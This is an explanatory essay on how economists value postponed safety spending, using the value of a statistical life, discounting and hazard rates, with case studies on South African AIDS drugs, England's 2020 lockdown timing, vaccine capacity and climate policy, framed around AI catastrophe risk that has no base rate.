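# Valuing Postponed Safety Investment Against a Risk With No Observed Base Rate

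## What is being valued when safety spending is put off

The cost of delay is the difference in outcome between acting against a danger now and taking the same action later. Economists and health analysts estimate it for air pollution, road accidents and disease, where records show how often these dangers kill and how well remedies work. It is much harder to estimate for an event that has never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

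Suppose soot from power plants kills 1,000 people a year in a country of 10 million. Filters would prevent 40% of these deaths and cost $5 billion to install. For simplicity, assume they never wear out and cost nothing to run. The government puts off installing them for two years.

From the third year on, the country is in the same position either way, so the whole effect of the delay falls in the first two years. In each of those years, 400 people die who would have lived in the counterfactual, where the government acts at once. That makes 800 deaths, or $8 billion if the government values each at $10 million. The government still has to buy the filters, so it gains only the use of $5 billion for two more years. At a discount rate of 3%, which reduces the present value of a cost or benefit by about 3% for each year until it occurs, a $5 billion bill due in two years is equivalent to $4.71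 billion now, so waiting saves $0.29 billion. Discounting the deaths at the same rate reduces their total from $8 billion to $7.65 billion. The delay therefore leaves the country about $7.4 billion worse off, or $6.6 billion at a discount rate of 7%.

Write m for deaths a year, e for the share that the remedy prevents, V for the value of preventing one death, r for the discount rate, K for the price of the remedy and D for the years of delay. Then:

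cost of delay = m × e × V × [1/(1+r) + … + 1/(1+r)^D] − K × [1 − 1/(1+r)^D]

Besides the remedy's price, which a supplier can quote, the calculation needs four inputs: the hazard (1,000 deaths a year), the remedy's effectiveness (40%), the value of a life ($10 million) and the discount rate (3%).

Regulators make this kind of calculation with real numbers. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its yearly limit on fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The EPA estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. Dividing the benefits by the deaths gives about $10 million per death prevented, so the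 invented example is close to actual practice.

Now suppose the 1,000 is missing because nobody has ever died of the danger. There is then no base rate, meaning no count of how often the danger has struck among comparable past cases. The value of a life and the discount rate are unchanged, but effectiveness is less certain, since nobody can count the deaths a remedy prevents when there have been none. The hazard is the first factor in the product, so without it the product cannot be calculated. The problem is what number to use instead, and how much the answer then depends on the other three factors.

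### Three decisions behind the word "delay"

People arguing about AI safety tend to conflate three decisions: how much to spend on safety, when to start spending, and whether to postpone the dangerous activity. In the soot example, these are how good a filter to buy, when to fit it, and whether to keep the plants shut until then.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what share of national income should go to making it safer. He begins by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). He bases the 1% on a survey rather than a record of past events. The median estimate of existential risk among the more than 2,500 AI researchers surveyed was 5% or 10%, depending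 on the wording of the question, and Jones picks a lower figure to be cautious.

Strictly speaking, the cost of delay concerns the choice of when to start spending, and his model does not include that choice. In the model, spending begins at once and the risk comes due about ten years later. His finding that at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending in most of his scenarios is therefore not enough on its own to work out the cost of starting two years late.

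Postponing AI is a separate decision from postponing safety spending, and it can be beneficial even when postponing safety spending is harmful. Installing the filters late causes deaths, while shutting the plants saves lives but gives up electricity. Jones treats postponing AI as a separate question and cites work on it. In an earlier paper, from 2024, he considers how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. Acemoglu and Lensman, also in 2024, showed that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible. The two decisions also interact, since a late filter kills nobody while the plants are shut, so any estimate of the harm from delay has to specify what is being delayed.

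### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million in these calculations is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the usual example, in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Dividing $100 by 1/100,000 gives the same $10 million.

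The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and small risks. EPA states that it does not measure what a person or a group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA's rules typically change a person's yearly chance of death by at most 1 in 1,000. The agency at one point proposed renaming the VSL "value of mortality risk reduction" and reporting it in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, a VSL of $10 million is $10 per micro-risk. Jones applies the same rate to a one-time chance of 1 in 100 that everyone dies together, and whether it can be extended that far is a separate dispute.

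Most of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates and try to hold everything else about the job and the worker constant. If a job pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the implied value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists make similar estimates from what people spend on safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors. The other main method is to survey people about what they would pay for a small reduction in risk.

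Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) lists the 26 estimates behind its own figure, which run from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars. EPA fits a statistical distribution to them and takes the mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, which is rather old for the basis of a number that Viscusi, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, calls the most important single economic parameter in the evaluation of US regulation. EPA warns that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and may reflect obsolete preferences. Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick (2023), in *Revisiting EPA’s VSL*, count 17 wage studies and five surveys in this base and conclude that newer research is rich enough for a revision.

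The risks that the workers accepted for pay also differ in kind from an AI catastrophe. EPA notes that people see risks differently depending on whether they are voluntary or involuntary, controllable or not, old or new, ordinary or catastrophic. Risks at work are fairly voluntary and familiar, while an AI catastrophe would be involuntary, new and outside people's control. Studies generally find that voluntariness and control affect how people value safety, but they disagree on the direction and size of the effect, so there is no accepted correction.

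Other US agencies now use somewhat higher values:

| Agency | Central VSL | Prices of |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | $14.1 million, for risks in 2026 | 2025 |
| Department of Transportation (DOT) | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 |

The first row comes from Kearsley (2026), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, which also gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The second comes from DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026. These values differ from EPA's partly because of three years of inflation and partly because HHS and DOT raise their values as real incomes grow, while EPA's central figure follows only prices. No central authority reconciles these values. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions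 for regulatory analysis, mentions values from $1 million to $10 million but recommends none in particular, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The budget office replaced that version in 2023 and brought it back in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

EPA still has an official VSL but has stopped using it for its most important purpose, valuing the health benefits of cutting fine soot and ozone. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) records that the agency announced the change on 12 January 2026, when it issued a rule on gas turbines. EPA said its past estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision". Resources for the Future replies that EPA had published ranges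 and sensitivity tests for decades, and that the agency's analysis for the rule has six lines on the uncertainty of costs. An opinion piece, Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul our air* (2026), adds that EPA has since put no value on cuts in nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide either, and has stopped estimating the number of lives saved.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least on the arithmetic. When costs have a dollar figure and benefits have none, the comparison treats the benefits as zero, which is also a point estimate and one that hardly anybody defends. The temptation to leave the benefits blank is much stronger for a danger with no data than for soot, which has decades of mortality data, and the blank has the same effect on the comparison.

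### Life-years and QALYs

With a VSL, the death of an 85-year-old counts the same as the death of a child. Analysts who want to count the years of life lost use life-years instead. Kearsley derives the price of a life-year from the VSL. An American aged 40, about the average age in the underlying studies, can expect to live 40.7 more years. Discounting at 3% reduces these to 23.1, and dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per life-year. Discounting at 7% leaves only 13.7 years and raises the price to $1,030,000, because the same VSL is divided by fewer years.

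A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) also accounts for health. Each year gets a weight from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), so ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, and a cure that restores full health for those ten years adds 3. The same 40-year-old has 33.6 QALYs ahead, or 19.5 after discounting at 3%, which puts the value of one QALY at $726,000.

If the soot kills mainly the old and frail, the estimated cost of the two-year delay is far lower when based on life-years lost than when based on deaths. EPA does not recommend converting a value per death into a value per life-year. The conversion assumes that every year of life has the same value, and some studies contradict that. Willingness to pay peaks in middle age in several of them, rises with age in others, and shows no clear pattern in the rest. The choice of unit matters less for a catastrophe that kills people of all ages alike.

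### Expected value, present value and hazard rate

Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance that all 10 million people in the example die has an expected value of 100,000 deaths. Recorded deaths from soot are close to the expected number every year, but the death toll from a single catastrophe is either zero or 10 million, never close to 100,000.

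Present value is what a future sum is worth today. An amount t years ahead is multiplied by 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* (Viscusi, 2006) gives this weight at a 3% rate as 0.97 after one year, 0.55 after 20, 0.23 after 50 and 0.05 after 100. For the turbine rule, EPA (2026) estimates the present value of compliance costs spread over 2027 to 2032 at $19.4 million with a 3% rate and $15.5 million with a 7% rate, a drop of a fifth. The rule also allows some operators net savings that depend on 30 years of cheaper fuel, and the present value of these savings falls by about 60%, from at least $53.2 million at 3% to at least $21.5 million at 7%. The further off the benefits are, the more their present value depends on the rate, and economists disagree about which rate is right.

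The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A hazard rate of 1% gives a 9.6% chance of catastrophe within ten years (1 − 0.99^10), slightly less than 10% because the event can only happen once. Suppose a safety measure would cut the rate by 40%, to 0.6%. Over a two-year delay, the chance of catastrophe is then 1.99% instead of 1.20%. The delay adds 0.79 percentage points of risk, or about 79,000 expected deaths in a country of 10 million if the catastrophe would kill everyone there.

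Jones models a single risk of catastrophe at the end of the decade, 1% in the baseline, instead of a yearly hazard rate. Spread evenly over ten years, that risk would be about 0.1% a year, but the two models imply different losses from delay. With a yearly hazard, the catastrophe can happen during the two years the government waits. In Jones's model it can happen only at the end of the decade, so the government loses two years of preparation by waiting. That loss may be large or very small, depending on whether money works as well in the last eight years as it would have over all ten.

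## How deaths and losses from delay are estimated when the threat is known

After a danger has struck, records supply most of what the calculation needs: how many people died, how many received the remedy and how well it worked. They cannot supply the counterfactual, because it never happened. Analysts have to construct it, usually in four steps:

1. Choose an earlier start that was feasible at the time.
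2. Estimate how many people the remedy would then have reached in each year.
3. Subtract the number it actually reached.
4. Multiply the gap by the benefit per person.

The soot example required no estimate of uptake, because a filter protects everybody from the day it is installed. Drugs and vaccines reach people gradually, so the loss from delay depends on a gap in coverage that changes from year to year.

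### Antiretroviral drugs in South Africa

In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa announced that zidovudine, one of the antiretroviral drugs that keep HIV in check, was toxic and that the government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that makes mothers less likely to pass the virus to their babies and that South Africa could have had free for five years. It also obstructed grants from the Global Fund, which finances AIDS programmes in poorer countries. In 2005 about 320,000 South Africans died of AIDS, almost 900 a day.

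Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, worked out what these decisions cost between 2000 and 2005. They assumed that the country could have treated 5% of the people who needed the drugs in 2000 and 50% by the end of 2005. Actual coverage came from the records of UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, and the World Health Organization. They then applied the gap between the two to the number of AIDS deaths in each year:

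| Year | AIDS deaths | Feasible coverage | Actual coverage | Gap (points) | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 5% | under 3% | 2 | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 10% | under 3% | 7 | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 20% | under 3% | 17 | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 30% | 3% | 27 | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 40% | under 10% | 30 | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 50% | 23% | 27 | 86,400 |

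The lives lost add up to 334,300. Where the records gave only an upper limit, such as "under 10%", the researchers subtracted the whole limit, which keeps the estimated gap low. They used an average gain from treatment of 6.7 years per patient, a figure for people who start the drugs late in the disease (starting earlier gives about 9.8). Multiplying the lives lost by 6.7 years gives 2.2 million person-years.

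A second calculation covers babies, about 60,000 of whom caught HIV from their mothers each year. Nevirapine could have reached 5% of infected pregnant women in 2000 and 55% in 2005, while actual coverage rose from under 3% to just under 30%. In a clinical trial, a single dose cut transmission by 47%. Applying that reduction to each year's gap between possible and actual coverage gives 35,532 avoidable infections. Each infection shortened a life by about 45 years, because life expectancy was 48 and an infected baby survived about three years without treatment. This adds 1.6 million lost person-years, for a total of 3.8 million. Babies account for more than two-fifths of the lost years, though they are only about a tenth of the people in the estimate.

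### Choosing the feasible start

Nearly every number in this estimate came from data or trials, but the researchers had to choose the feasible coverage, and the result depends heavily on it. Lowering peak coverage from 50% to 40% cut the estimated deaths by a third, to 226,800, while raising it to 70% increased them to 503,300. Using lower UNAIDS estimates of AIDS deaths would give 240,000. Changing the benefit of treatment to 5.3 or 10 years doesn't affect the number of deaths, but it changes the person-years lost to 1.8 million or 3.3 million.

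They defend the 50% figure mainly by comparing South Africa with its neighbours. By 2005 Botswana was treating 85% of the people who needed the drugs and Namibia 71%, with epidemics of similar scale and similar resources per head. Drug prices had also fallen sharply, and foreign money had become available. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that South Africa had 5.5 million people with HIV, more than the entire population of Botswana and Namibia combined, and it is harder to train staff and supply clinics for that many patients.

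The estimate also relies on some hindsight. A minister in 2000 could not have known how well Botswana's programme would do, because it began only in December 2001. But the deaths counted for 2000 and 2001 come to 24,300, or 7% of the total, so leaving them out hardly changes the estimate. A sceptic would have to argue that South Africa could not have reached anything like 30% or 40% coverage in 2003 and 2004, when its neighbours' programmes were well under way.

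Later events give the sceptic some support. South Africa eventually adopted a comprehensive treatment plan, but uptake still fell well short of what the planners expected, according to *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans*. Perhaps the health service could not expand that quickly. Or perhaps the same leaders were still delaying treatment; as Chigwedere and colleagues note, the health minister kept promoting lemon juice, beetroot and garlic. The data cannot separate these explanations. The case against the sceptic is stronger for nevirapine, because the drug was free, a single dose is simple to give, and 84% of pregnant women already saw a trained carer.

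The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared South Africa with one of its own provinces instead of with smaller countries. The Western Cape defied national policy and used antiretrovirals, and she estimated how many deaths and infections could have been prevented if the whole country had done so at the same rate. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her estimates as about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections. The Western Cape is one of the richer provinces, so whether the rest of the country could have matched it is still a judgement, but at least the comparison is within the same country and drug market.

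Two independent methods both put the deaths from the delay in the hundreds of thousands, but their totals match to within 3% partly by luck. Nattrass's figure covers nine years, 1999 to 2007, and the other covers six, so they average about 38,000 and 56,000 deaths a year. AIDSTruth, a website that campaigned against AIDS denial, treats the two totals as confirming each other, which overstates how closely they agree.

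### One week in March 2020

AIDS deaths in South Africa rose slowly over these years, so researchers could treat each year of delay almost separately. They can't do this for an epidemic that doubles every few days, because a late response changes how large the rest of the epidemic is.

England went into its first COVID-19 lockdown on the evening of 23 March 2020. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, built a model that moves simulated people between stages of infection, with separate compartments for hospitals and care homes. They fitted it to daily deaths, test results, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and antibody surveys. Then they moved the date of the lockdown and ran it again:

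| Lockdown | First-wave deaths in England, to 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

In this model, starting England's lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths, while waiting another week would have caused 84,200 additional deaths. Keeping the lockdown in place two weeks longer would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December.

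*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) uses a method that can be checked by hand. It finds that before any measures took hold, new cases grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day, which is 1.21^7, or 3.8, a week. Starting all measures a week earlier removes one week of this growth, so all later case numbers are divided by 3.8, a cut of 74%, which matches the paper's simulation. Starting two weeks earlier cuts them by 93%.

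Arnold and colleagues estimate that a one-week change would have led to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, compared with the 23,000 estimated by Knock and colleagues. Part of the difference probably comes from the scenario. Arnold and colleagues modelled both the voluntary distancing of mid-March and the lockdown as starting a week earlier, which removes a full week of unrestrained growth, whereas Knock and colleagues moved only the lockdown. The estimated effect of acting "a week earlier" therefore depends on which measures are moved.

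The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry adopted the lower number. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025) states that lockdown should have come one week earlier and that modelling shows there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England if it had. Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

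They have a point about the presentation. The interval in the original paper implies about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved, but the Inquiry's summary gives only a figure from the middle of that range. The interval also covers only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the model has the wrong cause.

Some of the slowdown may have happened without government action. In Arnold and colleagues' data, the daily growth factor fell from about 1.21 to 1.06 between 20 and 23 March, before the lockdown could have had any effect. It dropped below 1, meaning new cases began to fall, only in early April. The researchers attribute the first drop to the government's distancing advice and the second to the lockdown, but they state that this is an assumption. If people were staying at home because of the news from Italy, they would have done so without the advice, and government action a week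 earlier would have brought forward only part of the change.

*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of the whole island of Ireland, found that most of the earlier lockdowns it simulated would have substantially reduced hospital admissions. But it found no clear effect from starting the second lockdown seven days sooner. People had been cutting their contacts before that lockdown began.

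UnHerd (2025) makes a harsher version of the criticism. It calls the claim that locking down a week earlier would have nearly halved deaths "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. This goes too far, because an average over many lockdowns in many countries doesn't estimate the effect in one country during a week when cases were growing by a fifth every day.

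UnHerd also quotes more relevant evidence, a study in *Health Economics* that found no tendency for countries with earlier policies to have fewer excess deaths. This result is hard to interpret because governments choose when to act partly in response to how bad things look. Still, if acting a week earlier reliably halved deaths, comparisons across countries should show some sign of it, and its absence is a reason to be less confident in the 23,000 figure.

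The one-week version depends less on hindsight than one might expect. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that by 13 March it was clear that true case numbers were several times higher than previous estimates. A lockdown on 16 March would have meant acting within three days, which is fast, but the government did issue its voluntary advice that day. The two-week version does depend on hindsight, because it would have put England into lockdown on 9 March, the same day that Italy became the first country in Europe to impose one, using information that British ministers did not have. They lacked that information partly because testing capacity was so limited, which the Inquiry also counts as a failure.

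### Deaths postponed instead of prevented

Both lockdown estimates cover periods that end in the summer of 2020. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have become immune in the first.

Judging by their own estimates, the effect would have been substantial. The reproduction number, which is the average number of people each infected person infects, was 0.88 during England's second lockdown in November. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. Without immunity from the first wave, the same level of contact would have given 1.05, and cases would have kept growing. So some of the 23,000 might have died in the autumn instead, unless the government had also moved its autumn measures forward.

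Even postponing a death until the autumn was valuable, because the UK began vaccinating in December 2020. Someone who avoided infection for nine months had a good chance of avoiding severe illness altogether. Nobody in March could have counted on a vaccine arriving that soon, so in this case hindsight makes early action look better than it could have at the time.

Antiretrovirals do not cure HIV, so they would have postponed each of the 334,300 deaths, by an estimated average of 6.7 years per patient. "Lives lost" is a fair description only if the person-years are reported too, and Chigwedere and colleagues report both. They do not discount future years, which gives more weight to the deaths of babies, whose lost years extend furthest into the future.

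A soot filter raises the same question, since people who do not die of soot this year will die of something else later. Person-years measure how long the filter postpones those deaths, whereas a count of deaths averted by a certain date leaves out any postponement beyond that date, and so leaves out more when the date is closer.

### The value of faster vaccines

The estimates so far look backward. The same method can run forward, to decide whether speed is worth paying for.

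Early in 2021, with vaccines approved but scarce, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, asked what additional production capacity would be worth. They measured it in courses a year, a course being all the doses one person needs. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, set out the calculation. They divided the world into four groups of countries by income. Write h for a group's monthly loss from the pandemic, λ for the share of its people vaccinated so far, and f(λ) for the share of the loss that this coverage removes. Then:

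benefit = h × f(λ), summed over the four groups and over 24 months

The function f rises steeply initially because countries vaccinate old people and health workers first. Vaccinating the first quarter of the population removes 40% to 60% of the loss, and vaccinating 70% removes all of it.

The researchers estimated the worldwide loss at $500 billion a month in GDP alone, based on an International Monetary Fund forecast. They doubled this to $1 trillion to include illness, death, lost schooling and lasting economic damage. At that rate, the loss would total $24 trillion over 24 months if nobody were vaccinated. Capacity to produce 3 billion vaccine courses a year would prevent $17.4 trillion of that loss, or $5,800 per course of annual capacity.

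An additional billion courses of vaccine capacity would be worth $989 billion if it came online in April 2021 and $576 billion if it came online in July, so the three-month delay would cost $413 billion. Manufacturers were getting between $6 and $40 per course at the time, which gave them little commercial reason to hurry.

That $413 billion is far less than three months of the pandemic's total losses because existing factories would have been supplying vaccine in the meantime. The delay affects only what the new capacity adds. Multiplying the whole monthly toll by the months of delay assumes that nothing else was being done.

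The value of an additional billion courses depends on how many the existing factories supply. If they supplied 2 billion instead of 3 billion, the additional billion would be worth $1.94 trillion in April and $1.27 trillion in July. The value also depends on the shape of f. If every vaccination were equally valuable, regardless of who received it, the additional billion would be worth $1.41 trillion in April instead of $989 billion, and the first 3 billion would be worth $15.6 trillion instead of $17.4 trillion.

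The monthly loss is the least certain input. Scaling up other economists' estimates for the United States gives a global loss of $2.6 trillion or $3.5 trillion a month, which is why the researchers call their $1 trillion conservative. The highest estimate is seven times the GDP figure, and the estimated benefits rise in proportion to the monthly loss. The estimates vary this much even though the pandemic was a year old, its death toll was known, and vaccines had passed large trials.

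Two other studies, which measure infections and deaths rather than dollars, also support the emphasis on speed. *Population-Level Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Program in the United States* estimates that the American programme averted about 8 million infections in 13 weeks, and that vaccinating twice as fast would have averted another 1.71 million. *Clinical outcomes and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccination in South Africa* compares two simulated programmes. A programme with enough vaccine for 40% of the population, given at 300,000 vaccinations a day, led to fewer deaths than one with enough for 67%, given at 150,000 a day, in all four epidemic growth scenarios.

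### Climate policy and the rising price of the remedy

In the soot example, the one advantage of waiting was that the government kept its $5 billion for two more years. With climate change, however, waiting can make the remedy more expensive.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a government that starts late starts from a higher concentration. It can then keep its planned policy and accept more warming, or keep its target and cut emissions faster. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), by President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the cost of each option.

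If delay means that warming settles at 3°C above preindustrial levels instead of 2°C, the additional damage is about 0.9% of world output a year. The next degree would add another 1.2%. For scale, 0.9% of US output in 2014 was about $150 billion. If governments keep the same target despite the delay, the cost of meeting it rises by about 40% on average for each decade they wait.

The 40% figure comes from a meta-analysis of 16 studies, according to FERN's *White House report says delay is costly in climate change*. The Council warns that the most ambitious targets may become infeasible after a delay. A target that can't be met at any cost can't be included in an average of costs, so the 40% presumably describes only delays after which the target can still be met.

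A newer estimate for the United States is higher. Energy Innovation, a climate policy research group, used its own simulator to compare two paths to net-zero emissions by 2050, one starting in 2021 and the other in 2030. Spending on equipment, operation and fuel was nearly three-quarters higher with the late start. Quartz's *Waiting 10 years to start eliminating emissions will cost the US* gives the totals as about $8 trillion against $4.5 trillion. This estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which is an average over many models and targets, because it comes from a single model of one country with a fixed deadline. A fixed deadline makes a late start especially expensive, because the same work must be done in 20 years instead of 29.

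These estimates assume that the government acts once the wait is over. Many countries expect the incentive to cut emissions to grow as the damage worsens. Rong Wang of Fudan University tested that assumption in a 2025 study and concluded that waiting may weaken the incentive, according to AlphaGalileo's *Delayed Climate Mitigation Could Trigger a Socioeconomic Tipping Point*. If he is right, estimates that compare starting now with starting in ten years understate the loss, because some of the late starts will never happen.

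### The harms of acting early

Acting early also has drawbacks, which these estimates account for unevenly. The lockdown figures count only COVID-19 deaths, so they leave out the harm that the restrictions did to vulnerable people. They also leave out patients who stayed away from hospital, which the Inquiry lists among the risks of the "Stay At Home" campaign.

But an earlier lockdown would not necessarily have caused more of these harms. Arnold and colleagues estimate that if England had locked down one week earlier, it could have reached the same low level of infection after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. The Inquiry adds that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary. The comparison still needs to count the harms, and neither model does.

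For vaccines, the harm of acting early is mostly wasted money, because governments had to pay for factories before trials had shown which products worked. But with a benefit of $576 per course, capacity would be worth building even if it cost $40 per course, the highest price in the deals, and had only a one-in-fourteen chance of being useful.

Acting early can also mean accepting a less effective remedy. Castillo and colleagues calculated that, for one group of countries, a 70% effective vaccine available now does as much good as a 95% effective vaccine that arrives two months later. By that calculation, if the better vaccine is less than two months away, waiting for it is the right decision.

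Mbeki's argument had this form too. He claimed that the drugs were poisonous, and starting a poisonous drug early would have been worse than not starting it at all. But by then trials had measured the side effects, and regulators around the world had approved the drugs because the benefits were much larger, so his government could have known at the time that it was wrong. Chigwedere and colleagues rely on other studies that found the treatment highly cost-effective, rather than subtracting the cost of the programme from its benefits.

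### What came from observation

The four estimates rest on data to very different degrees:

| Case | Taken from data | Assumed or modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Antiretrovirals (Chigwedere and colleagues) | AIDS deaths, patients treated, survival on treatment, a trial of nevirapine | How fast a willing government could have expanded treatment |
| Lockdown (Knock and colleagues) | Daily deaths, tests, hospital admissions, antibody surveys | That the same order a week earlier would have changed behaviour as much |
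| Vaccines (Castillo and colleagues) | Populations, incomes, signed supply deals | Future losses, future production, how benefits rise with coverage |
| Climate policy (Council of Economic Advisers) | Warming and emissions so far | Damage at temperatures not yet reached, the cost of future technology |

The South African death counts are also estimates, since nobody certified every AIDS death, but UNAIDS based them on a real epidemic. The climate damage figure comes from a model, and its author, William Nordhaus, warns of large uncertainties.

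Some of the dangers the Council discusses, such as the rapid melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, have tipping points at unknown temperatures. For these, the Council's summary compares climate policy to insurance and argues for prudence, but it gives no probability and no cost per decade of delay.

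## Why discounting lives less than money can seem to favour endless delay

The estimates so far compared two given dates, such as 16 and 23 March. To find the best date, an analyst can repeat the comparison every year, asking whether it is worth waiting one more.

Suppose a programme has a single up-front cost C and yields benefits worth B in every year after it starts. Let r be the yearly return the money would earn elsewhere. Waiting a year saves rC but loses B, so it is worthwhile only if B is less than rC. Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011), in *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection*, give this rule for large projects such as roads and power stations, where building too early leaves expensive capacity idle.

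In the soot example, the filters cost $5 billion, so delaying them by a year saves $150 million at a 3% discount rate. The delay also leads to 400 deaths, so the saving is $375,000 per death. A government that values a life at $10 million should install the filters at once. It would be right to wait only if the filters prevented fewer than 15 deaths a year.

If the benefits are the same every year for ever, this rule is the same as the ordinary test of whether the programme is worth doing, because a permanent stream of B has a present value of B/r. The two tests can differ when benefits grow. Say a smaller filter costs $500 million and would prevent one death in the coming year, rising by 2% a year as the population downwind grows. At a 3% discount rate, and with each prevented death valued at $10 million, the filter's benefits have a present value of $1 billion, twice its cost. But the interest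 on $500 million is $15 million a year, and at first the filter's benefits are worth only $10 million a year. Under the rule, the government does best to wait about 20 years, until the filter would prevent 1.5 deaths a year. About 24 people die in the meantime. The justification for waiting is that $15 million a year could prevent 1.5 deaths a year elsewhere, at $10 million each, but the interest may not actually be spent that way.

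The cost of the remedy can also rise over time. According to Jenkins and colleagues, waiting is then worthwhile only if rC exceeds B plus the year's increase in C. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the cost of meeting climate targets rises 40% with each decade of delay. That is about 3.4% a year, which alone exceeds interest at 3%.

### How the cost per life falls with delay

The timing rule needs a price for a life. Many health analysts prefer not to set one and instead report a cost-effectiveness ratio, such as dollars per life saved or per QALY. They discount costs at a rate r and lives at a rate s. Some choose a lower rate for lives because it seems odd that a death should matter less because it happens later.

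Keeler and Cretin (1983), in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, showed what can go wrong. Suppose a programme costs C and saves L lives, whenever it starts. If it starts D years from now, its cost has a present value of C × e^(−rD), and the discounted number of lives is L × e^(−sD). (These weights are the continuous version of 1/(1+r)^D, and at low rates the two nearly agree.) Dividing the lives by the cost gives:

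lives saved per dollar = (L/C) × e^((r − s)D)

When r is higher than s, this number grows with D. With 3.5% for costs and 1.5% for lives, a ten-year delay multiplies it by e^0.2, or 1.22, so the programme looks 22% better. For a programme that costs $10 million and saves 100 lives, the calculation gives:

| Start | Present value of cost | Discounted lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
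| Now | $10.0 million | 100 | $100,000 |
| In 10 years | $7.0 million | 86 | $81,900 |
| In 50 years | $1.7 million | 47 | $36,800 |
| In 100 years | $0.3 million | 22 | $13,500 |

An official who picks the start date with the lowest cost per life will never start, because after ten years the calculation is the same and waiting another ten again looks 22% better.

Real guidelines have used wider gaps. *Discounting in Economic Evaluations* (Attema, Brouwer and Claxton, 2018) reports that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, discounted costs at 6% and health at 1.5% until 2004, and that Dutch guidelines adopted rates of 4% and 1.5% at about the time NICE dropped its own. By the formula, a ten-year delay would have looked 57% better in Britain and 28% better in the Netherlands.

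### How effective the programme has to remain

In *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*, the result holds only if the programme's ability to produce the benefit "does not diminish too quickly over time". If the lives saved by a dollar of spending fall by a fraction d each year, the exponent in the formula becomes (r − s − d)D, and delay looks better only while d is smaller than r − s.

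If analysts discount money at 3.5% a year and lives at 1.5%, delay will look attractive even if the programme loses up to 2% of its effectiveness a year, or 18% over ten years. If they do not discount lives at all, delay will look attractive even with losses of up to 3.5% a year.

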